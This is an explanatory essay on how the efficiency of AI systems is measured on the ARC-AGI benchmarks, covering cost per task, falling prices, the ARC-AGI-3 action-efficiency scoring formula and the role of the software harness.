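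A single human figure for sample efficiency also does not show how much people vary. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median participant solved nine of ten new games within ten lives. One game required players to try combinations of objects systematically. About a quarter of the participants did so efficiently, while 40% solved fewer than two of its four levels.

Newer models have narrowed the gap in at least one kind of game. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 games built from short strings of text, with hidden rules such as "Lilies grow only on the graves of roses." Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won 50 of them. At least one person won each game on a first attempt, but the players came largely from puzzle communities and academic contacts. The researchers used them only to check that the games could be won.

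Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the games. When the researchers told it the rules, it won 69, so almost all of the difficulty was in discovering them. On levels that both Gemini and people completed, Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49, which is not a significant difference. The comparison leaves out every level Gemini failed to complete, so it shows that the model learned efficiently only for the levels it completed.

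Battleday and colleagues rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as text, and Gemini beat all five in about as many steps as people took. Part of the models' difficulty with the original games may therefore come from reading a large picture, although five games are a small sample.

More thinking can also make up for slower learning. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public DiG-bench games, using the same simple software at three settings for reasoning effort. The model won 11 games at medium effort, 16 at high and 19 at the maximum. The limits on steps and lives were the same at all three settings, so the extra wins came from additional computation.

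## Efficiency counted in money and computation

GPT-6 Astra won more often on DiG-bench by reasoning for longer, but a count of steps doesn't include the cost of that extra reasoning. ARC Prize has reported a cost with every score since it released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025.

ARC Prize measured efficiency partly because a program could eventually solve the grid puzzles by trying every possible rule, if someone paid for enough computing time. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that intelligence is about finding the solution "efficiently, not exhaustively". It measured cost first because it considered this the most direct way to compare people with AI systems.

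### How to read a plot of score against cost

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each result's score against its cost per task. A system is on the Pareto frontier if no other system beats it on one measure while at least matching it on the other.

The table lists some ARC-AGI-2 results from late 2025 and early 2026. The figures for NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, and the two Gemini 3 Pro entries come from Chollet and colleagues. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Deep Think come from Vahdati and colleagues. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a newsletter article, and the result for GPT-5.2 comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

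| System | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24% | $0.20 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | $0.96 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | $1.90 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% | $2.20 | No |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% | $13.62 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 | No |

GPT-5.2 is off the frontier because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher at half the cost. Before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, GPT-5.2 would have been on the frontier. A system can be on the frontier without being good value. Gemini 3 Pro is on it only because it costs 15 cents less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored more than twice as high.

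Connected points on the leaderboard show how a single model's score and cost change with reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (April 2025) reported that raising the effort from low to medium increased the ARC-AGI-1 score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 21% to 42%, and that of the larger o3 from 41% to 53%. On ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the same change raised the cost from $0.05 to $0.23 for o4-mini and from $1.22 to $2.52 for o3.

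These curves flatten partly because more effort can raise the score only on tasks the model would otherwise get wrong, while the user pays for it on every task. When ARC Prize compared tasks o3 solved at both medium and high effort, the high setting consistently used more tokens to reach the same answers. In an extreme case from Chollet and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on it.

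A model's score can even fall at higher reasoning effort. At high effort, o3 returned answers for only 37 of the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 82% of those answers were right. ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard because too few answers came back, and warned that the missing tasks tended to be harder. Under its usual rule of marking missing answers wrong, o3 would have scored about 30%, well below its score at medium effort.

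### The o3 preview

Cost became part of the result in December 2024, when OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test a preview of o3. Earlier OpenAI models had made little progress on ARC-AGI-1, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two settings that OpenAI chose. The settings differ in the number of samples, which are separate runs of the model on the same task.

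| 100 semi-private tasks | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per task, latest estimate | $27 | $4,560 |

The model averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so it apparently didn't think for longer on each attempt at the higher setting. It made about 170 times as many attempts, which raised the score by 12 points.

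ARC Prize argued that the result was more than brute force, because no amount of computation would have brought GPT-4 to the same level. It is probably right that GPT-4 could not have reached that level, but extra computation did help older models. For example, the program built on GPT-4o that solved 42% of the public evaluation tasks also relied on many samples.

### Three prices for the same run

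OpenAI never sold the o3 preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost using another model's price, and it has twice changed which model it uses. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) records the first published cost of the low-compute run on the 400 public tasks as $6,677. That run used 111 million tokens, so the price was about $60 per million. ARC Prize did not give a cost for the high-compute runs at the time, but said they used 172 times as much computation.

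In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a much more expensive OpenAI model, and listed the low-compute setting at $200 per task. In December 2025, it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The table multiplies each price by the number of tokens used on the semi-private tasks.

| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Low compute, per task | High compute, per task |
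|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Published figures for the high-compute setting vary accordingly. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-2* gives $20,000 per task, which fits none of the three prices. ARC Prize seems to have missed one row of its results page in the last revision. The page still lists the low-compute run on the public tasks at $167 per task, ten times the original figure, although it would be $22 at $80 per million tokens.

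The choice of price also mattered for the ranking. The low-compute run took first place on ARC Prize's public leaderboard because it cost less than the $10,000 limit. At the March 2025 price, the 100 semi-private tasks alone would have cost about $20,000.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and that customers would get less test-time compute than the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set but did not train the released model directly on ARC tasks. At medium effort, the released model scored 53%, about 23 points below the preview's cheaper setting. It did not return seven of the 100 answers, and getting all seven right would have raised its score to 60%.

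### How the cost of a high score fell

Within about 14 months, the high-compute preview had become one of the most expensive ways to get a good score on ARC-AGI-1. Vahdati and colleagues list three systems that had passed it by February 2026. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from an ARC Prize announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
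|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, high compute | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The cost fell by a factor of almost 8,800 from the first row to the last. Vahdati and colleagues calculate a 390-fold fall from the o3 preview to GPT-5.2 Pro and attribute it largely to less parallel sampling. A single sample from the o3 preview cost about $4.45. If Gemini 3.1 Pro works in a single pass, the drop from 1,024 samples to one accounts for a factor of about a thousand in the 8,800-fold fall, and cheaper or shorter reasoning accounts for only a factor of nine. Models still had to improve a great deal for one attempt to be enough.

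Costs fell less at the preview's cheaper setting. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 per task, about the same score as the low-compute preview. The latest estimate of the preview's cost is about 54 times as high, and the $200 figure that the *Addendum* uses is about 400 times as high. Costs had fallen sooner at lower scores. The Decoder reported that o4-mini scored 21% for about five cents per task, while a similar result with o1-pro had cost about $11.

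Models were much less efficient on ARC-AGI-2 at first. When it came out, ARC Prize estimated from partial results that the low-compute o3 preview would score about 4%, at $200 per task. It guessed that the high-compute version might reach 15 to 20% for thousands of dollars. By early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was scoring 77% for less than a dollar. In July, *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described GPT-5.6 as scoring over 90% on both versions of the benchmark at a negligible cost per task.

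Part of these savings may come from training on similar puzzles, which lowers the cost per task but does not count towards it.

### What a human solver costs

In December 2024, ARC Prize put the cost of having a person solve an ARC-AGI-1 task at roughly $5, plus "mere cents in energy". For ARC-AGI-2 it reported $17 per task, based on the attendance fees and $5 bonuses it had paid its testers. It had set the attendance fee to encourage turnout, but only 70% of those who registered came. ARC Prize thinks the real limit for people is probably $2 to $5 per task, but it reports $17 because that figure reflects the data it collected.

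ARC Prize does not show how it calculated the $17, but the study's later totals give a similar result. At $132.50 each, the midpoint between the lowest and highest fees, the 515 sessions would have cost about $68,000. The testers solved 8,277 test inputs, or roughly 6,100 tasks at about 1.35 inputs per task, which would have earned them about $31,000 in bonuses. Dividing the $99,000 total by the number of tasks solved gives about $16 per task.

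For AI systems, however, ARC Prize divides the cost by the number of tasks attempted. The testers attempted about 9,900 tasks, so the human figure calculated the same way would be about $10 per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's $0.96 per ARC-AGI-2 task can be set against each of these figures.

| Human cost per task | What it represents | Human cost ÷ machine cost |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | ARC Prize's published figure | 18 |
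| $10 | The same payments per task attempted | 10 |
| $2 to $5 | ARC Prize's estimate of the real limit | 2 to 5 |
| 2 cents, for example | Energy alone | 0.02 |

The machine is cheaper than a person in the first three rows and about 50 times as expensive in the last. Other writers also reach opposite conclusions. The forum post on the human baseline says that AI has overtaken people in cost-efficiency, because GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task and testers earned their fee plus $5 per solved task. Vahdati and colleagues say that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much as "human cognitive effort".

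An employer would compare a model's cost with wages, but the testers' pay was high, at $77 an hour or more before bonuses, and wages differ between countries. The median attempt at an ARC-AGI-2 test input took 2.3 minutes, which costs $1.15 at $30 an hour and about 12 cents at $3 an hour. The same model would be slightly cheaper than the higher-paid worker and eight times as expensive as the lower-paid one, even if both workers solved the puzzle in the same way.

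### Compute limits in the contests

ARC Prize's contests on Kaggle limit the computing budget for each entry. In 2025, each submission got about $50 worth of computing on four Nvidia L4 graphics chips, twice the previous year's allowance. That budget covered 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. Entries could not use the internet, which ruled out calling a commercial model, and winners had to publish their code.

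ARC Prize offered $700,000 to the first team to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-2 within these limits. The best entry, NVARC, scored 24% at 20 cents per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the target a few months later, but it cost more than twice what the contest allowed and would have been ineligible regardless of cost.

A contest limit is easier to interpret than a price, because everyone uses the same chips and no company can lower its apparent cost by selling at a loss. But the limit covers only the computation during the test, so a team can train its system for months on its own machines before submitting it.

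### What a price leaves out

Companies set their own price per token, and outsiders rarely know how it relates to the cost of running the model. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that many providers have spare capacity and sell below their running costs to win customers. If so, a low cost per task may partly reflect a subsidy from investors. Other companies may charge a large margin, which makes their models look less efficient than they are. Large customers also negotiate undisclosed discounts.

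Prices also leave out training, and developers can spend more on training to reduce the cost of running a model. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it to imitate a larger one, until it is as good as a model that costs more to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the computation per answer by a factor of ten takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. This can save money for a company whose model will answer billions of questions. On a benchmark with a few hundred tasks, though, it moves nearly all of the cost into training, which cost per task does not include.

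Token counts would avoid some of these problems, since they do not change when a company changes its prices. Anyone can recalculate the o3 preview's cost today only because its token counts are known. But a token from a large model takes far more computation than one from a small model, and people don't use tokens to solve tasks.

Time can be measured for both people and machines, but a machine can run many computations at once. The high-compute o3 preview used about 170 times as much computation as the low-compute version but took only about 11 times as long. A company with enough chips could reduce the time further without making the system any more efficient.

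Energy is in principle the fairest common unit, because brains and chips both use it and, unlike price, it doesn't include a profit margin. However, AI companies don't usually say how much energy an answer took, and the amount depends on their hardware as well as on the model. ARC Prize called cost only "a solid starting point" and expected the industry to look for a better measure. Until companies publish more, a price and a token count are probably the most that outsiders can get.

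### How fast prices are falling

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. Among models on the frontier of price and performance, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on science questions and 11.7 on competition mathematics. The estimate for software problems was 4.7, but it rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

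They also tried to separate the causes by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On the science questions, the cost of reaching a given score with these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.43, which leaves 3.2 for better models and software. They attribute the rest of the overall 5.3, a factor of about 1.15, to shrinking profit margins. On the mathematics problems, they used the same method and attribute a factor of 2.5 to margins.

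Reaching a fixed score became cheaper, but the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because each new record took larger models and longer reasoning. Among models on the frontier of price and performance, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the benchmark was held constant. Record scores rose about 48% faster than that cost-adjusted rate, so a chart of records alone would have overstated progress for someone with a fixed budget.

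Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. He combined thousands of list prices with a general capability measure based on 64 benchmarks to estimate how the price per token changed for models of equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, this price fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. When he handled errors in the capability measure in other ways, with or without benchmarks that might be contaminated, the estimates ranged from 29% to 59%.

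Gundlach and colleagues follow the models that offer the most for the money, whereas Zhu averages over the whole market. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, they too found smaller price declines. But this does not explain the whole gap, because Zhu found that even the cheapest fairly capable models fell in price by only about 37 to 57% a year. The studies also cover different periods. In Zhu's main estimate, the entire fall took place in 2025, with none in the first seven months of 2026.

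Zhu counts the price per token, and newer models tend to use more tokens per task, so one might expect his figure to be the larger one. An earlier version of his paper also reported a result for the cost per completed task. Zhu has withdrawn it because he had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and could not tell whether the cost per task had risen or fallen. He cites Emberson and Roodman, of the research organisation Epoch AI, who estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023, but notes that he cannot test this with his data.

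Gundlach and colleagues' measure is closer to ARC Prize's cost per task, because both include the number of tokens. In both studies, providers rarely cut the price of an existing model by much, and most of the fall comes from new models. The ARC-AGI-1 costs fell faster than either study's findings would suggest, even at the preview's cheaper setting. However, Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold annual fall at the highest scores on the science questions, so a steep drop near the top of a benchmark is not unique to ARC.

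### Cost limits do not last

If prices keep falling, any limit stated in dollars will eventually exclude no systems. The high-compute o3 preview cost about 270 times ARC Prize's figure of $17 for a person. With prices falling 5 to 10 times a year, the rates given by Gundlach and colleagues, a machine would have needed about two and a half to three and a half years to match the human cost at that score. GPT-5.2 Pro did it in about one year. A system that fails a cost limit today may meet it next year without learning any more efficiently, because chips got cheaper or a provider cut its margin.

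This is a strong objection to using a dollar limit as a lasting definition of human-level efficiency. It matters less for comparing systems tested in the same month, when market prices are roughly the same for all of them. Fixing the chips used in a contest also removes the effect of cheaper hardware, although better software will still make the target easier to reach, as it should.

Prices may not keep falling, particularly if providers are selling at a loss. Even if an old benchmark becomes cheap to solve, a new one may not be. In March 2025, ARC Prize listed the low-compute o3 preview at $200 per task on both versions of the grid puzzles, with scores of 76% on the first and about 4% on the second.

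## Efficiency counted in actions: the ARC-AGI-3 score

The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took on the same levels. It leaves out money, so falling computing prices do not affect it. ARC Prize calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray").

### From one level to a total

```
ratio        =  human baseline actions / system's actions

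level score  =  ratio squared, at most 115%
                (zero if the system does not finish the level)

game score   =  sum of (level number × level score) / sum of all level numbers,
                at most the share of the weight that finished levels carry

total score  =  average of the game scores
```

ARC Prize has used these rules since April 2026. When the benchmark came out in March, a level could earn at most 100%, and the baseline was the second-best player's action count instead of the upper median.

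A hypothetical game has five levels, with human baselines of 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 actions. A system matches the baselines on levels one and four, takes twice as many actions on levels two and three, and never finishes level five.

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Ratio | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
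| 3 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Unfinished | – | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The system earns 6.25 points and the weights add up to 15, so its game score is 41.7%. The unfinished level carries a third of the weight, so even perfect play on the other four would have earned only 66.7%. Without squaring the ratio, the system would earn twice as many points on levels two and three, and its game score would be 50%.

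The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* also uses five levels, but the designers required at least six per game. Zeng and colleagues count 183 levels in the 25 public games, with six to ten in each. The last level therefore carries less weight than in the example. It counts for 29% of the score in a game with six levels and 18% in a game with ten, while the first level counts for about 5% and 2%.

ARC Prize added the squaring and the rising weights shortly before the launch, in a 9 March version of its toolkit, the published software for running and scoring the games (ARC Prize, 2026). Before that, a game score was apparently the plain average of the ratios, which would have given the invented system 60%.

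This matters for comparisons with the 2025 preview contest, which StochasticGoose won with 12.58%. StochasticGoose, a small neural network, took about 14,000 actions for each level it finished, so it would probably score close to zero under the current rules. The leading language models of March 2026 all scored below 1%, but their lower scores don't show that they played worse than StochasticGoose.

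*ARC-AGI-3* credits the idea behind the formula to a measure from robot navigation called Success weighted by Path Length (SPL). A robot scores zero if it fails to reach its destination. Otherwise, its score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took, so a robot that travels 20 metres when 10 would have been enough scores 50%.

SPL doesn't square the efficiency ratio, and it compares a robot's path with the shortest possible route, which the tester can find on a map. RHAE compares a system with people who are seeing the game for the first time and have to explore it. A system can use fewer actions than these people, so RHAE needs a cap. SPL doesn't need one because no robot can beat the shortest route.

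### Why each level has its own score

The designers decided against the simpler method of adding up the actions over a whole game and dividing once, because levels differ so much in length. In the game vc33, level one takes fewer than five actions and level six takes about 50.

Suppose the human counts on two such levels are 5 and 50 actions, and a system takes 10 and 50. The system is half as efficient as people on the short level, but dividing the human total by the system's total gives 55/60, or 92%, which almost hides that inefficiency. Scoring each level separately shows where a system starts to struggle. It also stops a system from wasting actions on one level and staying within its budget for the game by saving them on another.

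The designers wanted later levels to count for more, so they chose a simple weight, the level number. With equal weights, the tutorial level, which a system can sometimes finish by chance, would count as much as the hardest one.

Every game then counts equally in the total, however many levels it has. In the toolkit's competition mode, which is compulsory for the Kaggle contest, an entry can't raise its average by skipping hard games, because the average includes games it never opened, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit*. An entry may open each game only once, and it can restart a level but not the whole game. Without these restrictions, it could learn a game in one run and play it efficiently in the next.

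### The cap on fast play

A system may find a shortcut that no tester saw. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a level with a baseline of 20 actions that a system finishes in 2 by exploiting a glitch. The ratio is 10 and its square is 100. Without the cap on each level's score, a system that did this on the first level of a five-level game would score at least 667% for the game, even if it finished nothing else.

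ARC Prize noticed that, under the original cap of 100%, players could beat the baseline comfortably on nearly every level and still score below 100% overall, because good levels could not make up for one weak one. It raised the cap to 115% on 14 April, the date given in its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). In the invented game, a system that earns 115% on each of the first four levels can now take 59 actions on level five, where the baseline is 50, and still get full marks.

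The higher cap could have let a system score 76.7% without finishing level five, because four levels at 115% earn 11.5 of the 15 points. ARC Prize prevented this in the same version of the toolkit by limiting a game score to the finished levels' share of the total weight. The limit is 66.7% in this case and 100% for a finished game.

The change was also meant to let a system score 100% even if it falls below the median human on some levels. A perfect score therefore no longer means that a system has matched or beaten the median human on every level of every game, although ARC Prize wrote in its announcement of the new rules that it does.

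One of momom2's complaints is that the score cannot measure performance above the human level, and the April change hardly affects this. For example, Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema and ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in it on the public games. The system scored 99.2%, even though it finished all 25 games, used fewer actions than the human baseline in every one, and needed 57% of the human total.

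Six of the games scored below 100%, so the system must have played some levels too inefficiently for its efficiency on other levels to make up for them under the cap. A system that took a tenth of the human actions on every level would score 100%, less than one point more than Schema. The cap suits ARC Prize's aim of measuring the remaining gap between machines and people, but it makes RHAE a poor way to rank systems that have closed the gap.

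### The cut-off at five times the human count

*ARC-AGI-3* also limits how many actions a system can take on each level. If people need 10 actions, ARC Prize stops the system after 50. It does this to limit costs, because a full test of a leading model at high reasoning effort could cost tens of thousands of dollars in early 2026.

The system loses very little on the level itself, because a system that takes exactly five times the human action count earns only 4% on it. If the invented system had finished level five in 250 actions, its game score would have risen from 41.7% to 43%.

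A system can lose much more of its score on the levels it never reaches. Players have to finish one level before they see the next, so the cut-off presumably ends the game. Suppose a system needs 60 actions to finish the first level of the invented game, where people took 10, and would then match people on the other four. It would score 93.5% without the cut-off and zero with it.

The designers accept that the limit may lower scores somewhat. It most affects a system that starts slowly and then masters the game, as a model might if it has to discover the controls by trial and error. Chollet has answered complaints about the limit by pointing out that it applies only to moves in the game. A model can use unlimited computation between moves, along with any tools its provider has built in.

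### Before or after squaring

The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio of human actions to system actions, then squares it. The order makes no difference if the cap is 1, because 1 squared is 1. But with a cap of 1.15, a system could score up to 132% on a level, because 1.15 squared is about 1.32.

In its scoring documentation, ARC Prize gives a different maximum, 1.15 per level, although it also describes the cap as "1.15x human baseline", which sounds like a limit on the ratio.

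The difference can be large. Suppose a system uses half as many actions as a human on levels one to four of the invented game and twice as many on level five.

| | Cap after squaring | Cap before squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Each of levels one to four | 115% | 132% |
| Level five | 25% | 25% |
| Game score | 85% | 96.5% |

The release notes for the published code support the lower figure. In them, ARC Prize describes the April change as raising the "per-level score cap from 100% to 115%", which means the cap applies to the finished score. Zeng and colleagues also apply the cap after squaring in their formula. ARC Prize's software would therefore almost certainly report 85%.

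The order also affects how few actions a system must take to earn the full bonus. It needs about 7% fewer than the human baseline if the cap is applied after squaring, but would need 13% fewer if the cap were applied first.

### What squaring does to a chart of progress

*ARC-AGI-3* justifies squaring the ratio with the example of a system that takes twice as many actions as people. Without squaring, the system would score 50%, which the designers consider too generous for such inefficient play. They want the score to separate systems close to human efficiency from those that are clearly worse. The Decoder describes the aim as devaluing brute-force strategies.

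The argument supports a steeper penalty but not a particular exponent. Cubing the ratio would separate the same systems even more sharply, and a system that took twice as many actions as the human would score 12.5%. The choice of exponent strongly affects how progress looks. The table shows one level with a baseline of 10 actions, which four successive systems finish in fewer and fewer actions.

| System's actions | Multiple of human count | Plain ratio | Level score |
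|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 20% | 4% |
| 30 | 3 | 33% | 11% |
| 20 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The first improvement saves 20 actions and adds 7 percentage points, while the last saves only 10 actions and adds 75 points. Each system is a clear improvement on the one before, but someone who saw only the scores would think that progress had nearly stalled before a sudden breakthrough. Dividing by the system's actions causes part of this effect, since the unsquared ratio also rises fastest at the end, and squaring makes the effect much stronger.

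As soon as the benchmark came out in March 2026, critics called this scoring skewed and complained that it doesn't show how many levels a model has finished. They were right about the second point. The invented system scored 41.7% without finishing the game, and a system that finished every level with about 1.55 times the human actions would get the same score. A company choosing between them couldn't tell from the score which one had finished the game.

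momom2 goes further and calls the score close to a binary measure of whether a system matches the best human or not. If that were true, a chart of scores would stay near zero until systems reached human efficiency and then jump to the top. It is a fair description of how the score treats systems that need three or more times the human count. Closer to the human level, the score still makes distinctions. A system that takes 10% more actions than people gets 83%, one that takes 25% more gets 64%, and one that takes 50% more gets 44%. The comparison with the best human is also wrong for the current rules, which use the median of the people who finished the level.

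Chollet defended the launch baseline as well within reach, because even the best first-time players used far more actions than someone who already knew the game would need. His argument addresses the objection that the baseline was too strict, but not the shape of the curve. The easiest remedy is to publish the score alongside the share of levels or games finished. Zeng and colleagues do this for their own results, listing the games won and the games with full marks.

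Models scored very low at launch mainly because they finished very few levels, not because the ratio is squared. If the cut-off is five times the baseline, every finished level has a ratio of at least 20%, so removing the square would raise a total score by at most a factor of five. The best model at launch scored 0.37% and would still have scored less than 2% without squaring.

The same reasoning puts limits on how much of the later improvement could be an effect of the formula. A finished level earns at least 4%, so GPT-5.5's total of 0.43% means that the levels it finished carried at most about 11% of the weight. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in September means that the levels it finished carried at least 62.7%, because a game score can't exceed that share. Squaring may have made the rise look more sudden, but most of it must reflect levels that earlier models could not finish within the limit.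 (The 11% is approximate. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the cut-off in terms of what a person needs "on average", which may differ from the scoring baseline.)

### A new order among the launch models

In the first scores, which The Decoder reported in March, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.26%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.00%. In ARC Prize's revised figures from April, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third place to first with 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 fell to 0.20%.

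The new scoring rules alone cannot explain this, because applying the April rules to the March recordings could not have lowered any model's score. The more lenient baseline and the higher cap can only raise a level score or leave it unchanged. The new limit on game scores would not have affected the March results, because a game score could not exceed that limit when each level earned at most 100%.

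GPT-5.4's lower score must therefore come from something else, such as a new run, different settings or changes to the games. ARC Prize lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games alongside the new scoring rules. The official scores come from the semi-private games, but if ARC Prize revised those too, it would have had to test the models again. A model can also play the same game differently from run to run. ARC Prize has not given a reason for the new order, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

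The ranking depended on little play. The official score is an average over 55 games, so GPT-5.4's loss of 0.06 points amounts to 3.3% of one game's score. Finishing the first level of a six-level game at human pace is worth 4.8% of that game's score, so GPT-5.4 could have lost its 0.06 points by playing a single tutorial level less well. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.25 points, or about 14% of one game's score, which is about what a system earns for finishing the first two levels of a six-level game at human pace.

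Grok 4.20 could have finished a level and still scored 0.00%. Completing one opening level in five times the human number of actions would add about 0.003 points to the total, which rounds to zero. The launch scores were good evidence that all four models were far below people, but they were no basis for ranking the models.

### Free thinking between moves

An action count ignores how much a person or a machine thinks before each move. This makes the two easier to compare, because nobody can count a person's thoughts and there is no accepted way to convert a model's tokens into minutes of human thinking.

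*ARC-AGI-3* gives three reasons for measuring efficiency by actions alone. Counting actions penalises a system that tries everything until something works, and it allows a direct comparison with people. It also serves as a proxy for both data and risk, since a player who makes fewer moves sees fewer states of the game and has fewer chances to lose.

The claim about risk is the weakest of these. The score counts the actions a player wastes by losing a life but adds no penalty for the loss itself. Two systems that each finish a level in 20 actions therefore get the same score, even if one loses two lives and the other never comes close to losing one. That difference would matter a great deal for a robot or for software that can delete files.

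An action count also combines exploration with execution. A system that spends ten moves testing the controls and then takes the shortest route gets the same score as one that understands the game at once but takes a route ten moves longer. For people, *ARC-AGI-3* separates exploration from execution by comparing the best first attempts with an estimate of the fewest moves possible for someone who already knows the game. It attributes the difference to exploring and learning the rules. The same comparison for AI systems would show whether a model scored badly because it learned slowly or because it planned badly.

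People and machines also have different reasons to save actions. For a person, pressing a key takes much less time and effort than thinking carefully. ARC Prize asked testers to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. Their bonus for finishing a game did not depend on the number of moves, so it often made sense to try a key and see what happened. Still, some testers restarted levels to find a more efficient solution.

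The prompt for models doesn't mention efficiency either, but a developer who has read the scoring rules can build a system that computes for a long time before each action. ARC Prize limits a scoring session to 24 hours, which is far more time than a tester had. The human baselines may contain more actions than they would if testers had known that every action counted. ARC Prize could check this by telling a new group of testers about the scoring and comparing their action counts with the baselines.

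Most importantly, the score doesn't count trial and error that happens outside the game. Zeng and colleagues' harness has a model write a program that imitates the game and then search for a solution inside that copy. On one level of ls20, the search went through 795 different states to find a 15-move plan. This search used no actions, but exploring the same states in the real game would have taken hundreds and reduced the score to almost nothing.

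This is arguably what the benchmark should reward. The search works only if the copy is accurate, and the system has to learn the rules from real moves before it can write an accurate copy. People also imagine the results of a move before making it. Chollet's 2019 formula supports this view, since it gives a system a lower score for needing more experience but has no term for computation.

But a high score then shows that the system needed little experience of the game, not that it thinks as efficiently as a person. Few people could keep 795 positions in mind, and computation can replace some of the insight a person would use. An experiment by Zeng and colleagues on the fifth level of ls20 suggests how large this effect can be. Claude Opus 4.8 took 65 actions when it could use the harness's search tools. Without them it had to work out its routes by hand and took 233, although its program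 had correctly predicted all 252 moves recorded before the level began. If the human baseline for that level were 65 actions, the model would have scored 100% with the search tools and 8% without them.

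## Model or system: how the surrounding software changes the score

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. In ARC-AGI-3 each move is a new request, so the model's only information about the current game is what the harness, the software connecting it to the game, includes in that request. The harness sends the current picture with some record of the game so far, finds the chosen action in the model's reply and passes it to the game. *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, ARC Prize's documentation for its own software, also says that the harness sends another request if a structured reply is invalid.

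This hardly matters for a grid puzzle, which a model can answer in one reply. But a game may take hundreds of moves, and on move 200 the model may need something it learned on move 12.

### What passes from one move to the next

Suppose a model finds on move 12 that ACTION5 rotates a piece, and plans to rotate the piece twice more and then push it left. A reasoning model usually works this out in private reasoning before its visible reply, which may be just "ACTION5". If the harness passes on only the replies and the pictures, the model can see on move 13 that it chose ACTION5 and that the piece turned, but it has to work out the plan again.

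The record also gets too long. ARC Prize's official harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allows at most 42 pictures. The sixth level of vc33 takes people about 50 actions, so by the end of it the harness would have dropped the tutorial and the start of the level.

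The alternative to dropping messages is compaction, which replaces a long record with a summary. A summary loses detail, but it can keep a rule learned on the first level after the pictures that revealed it are gone.

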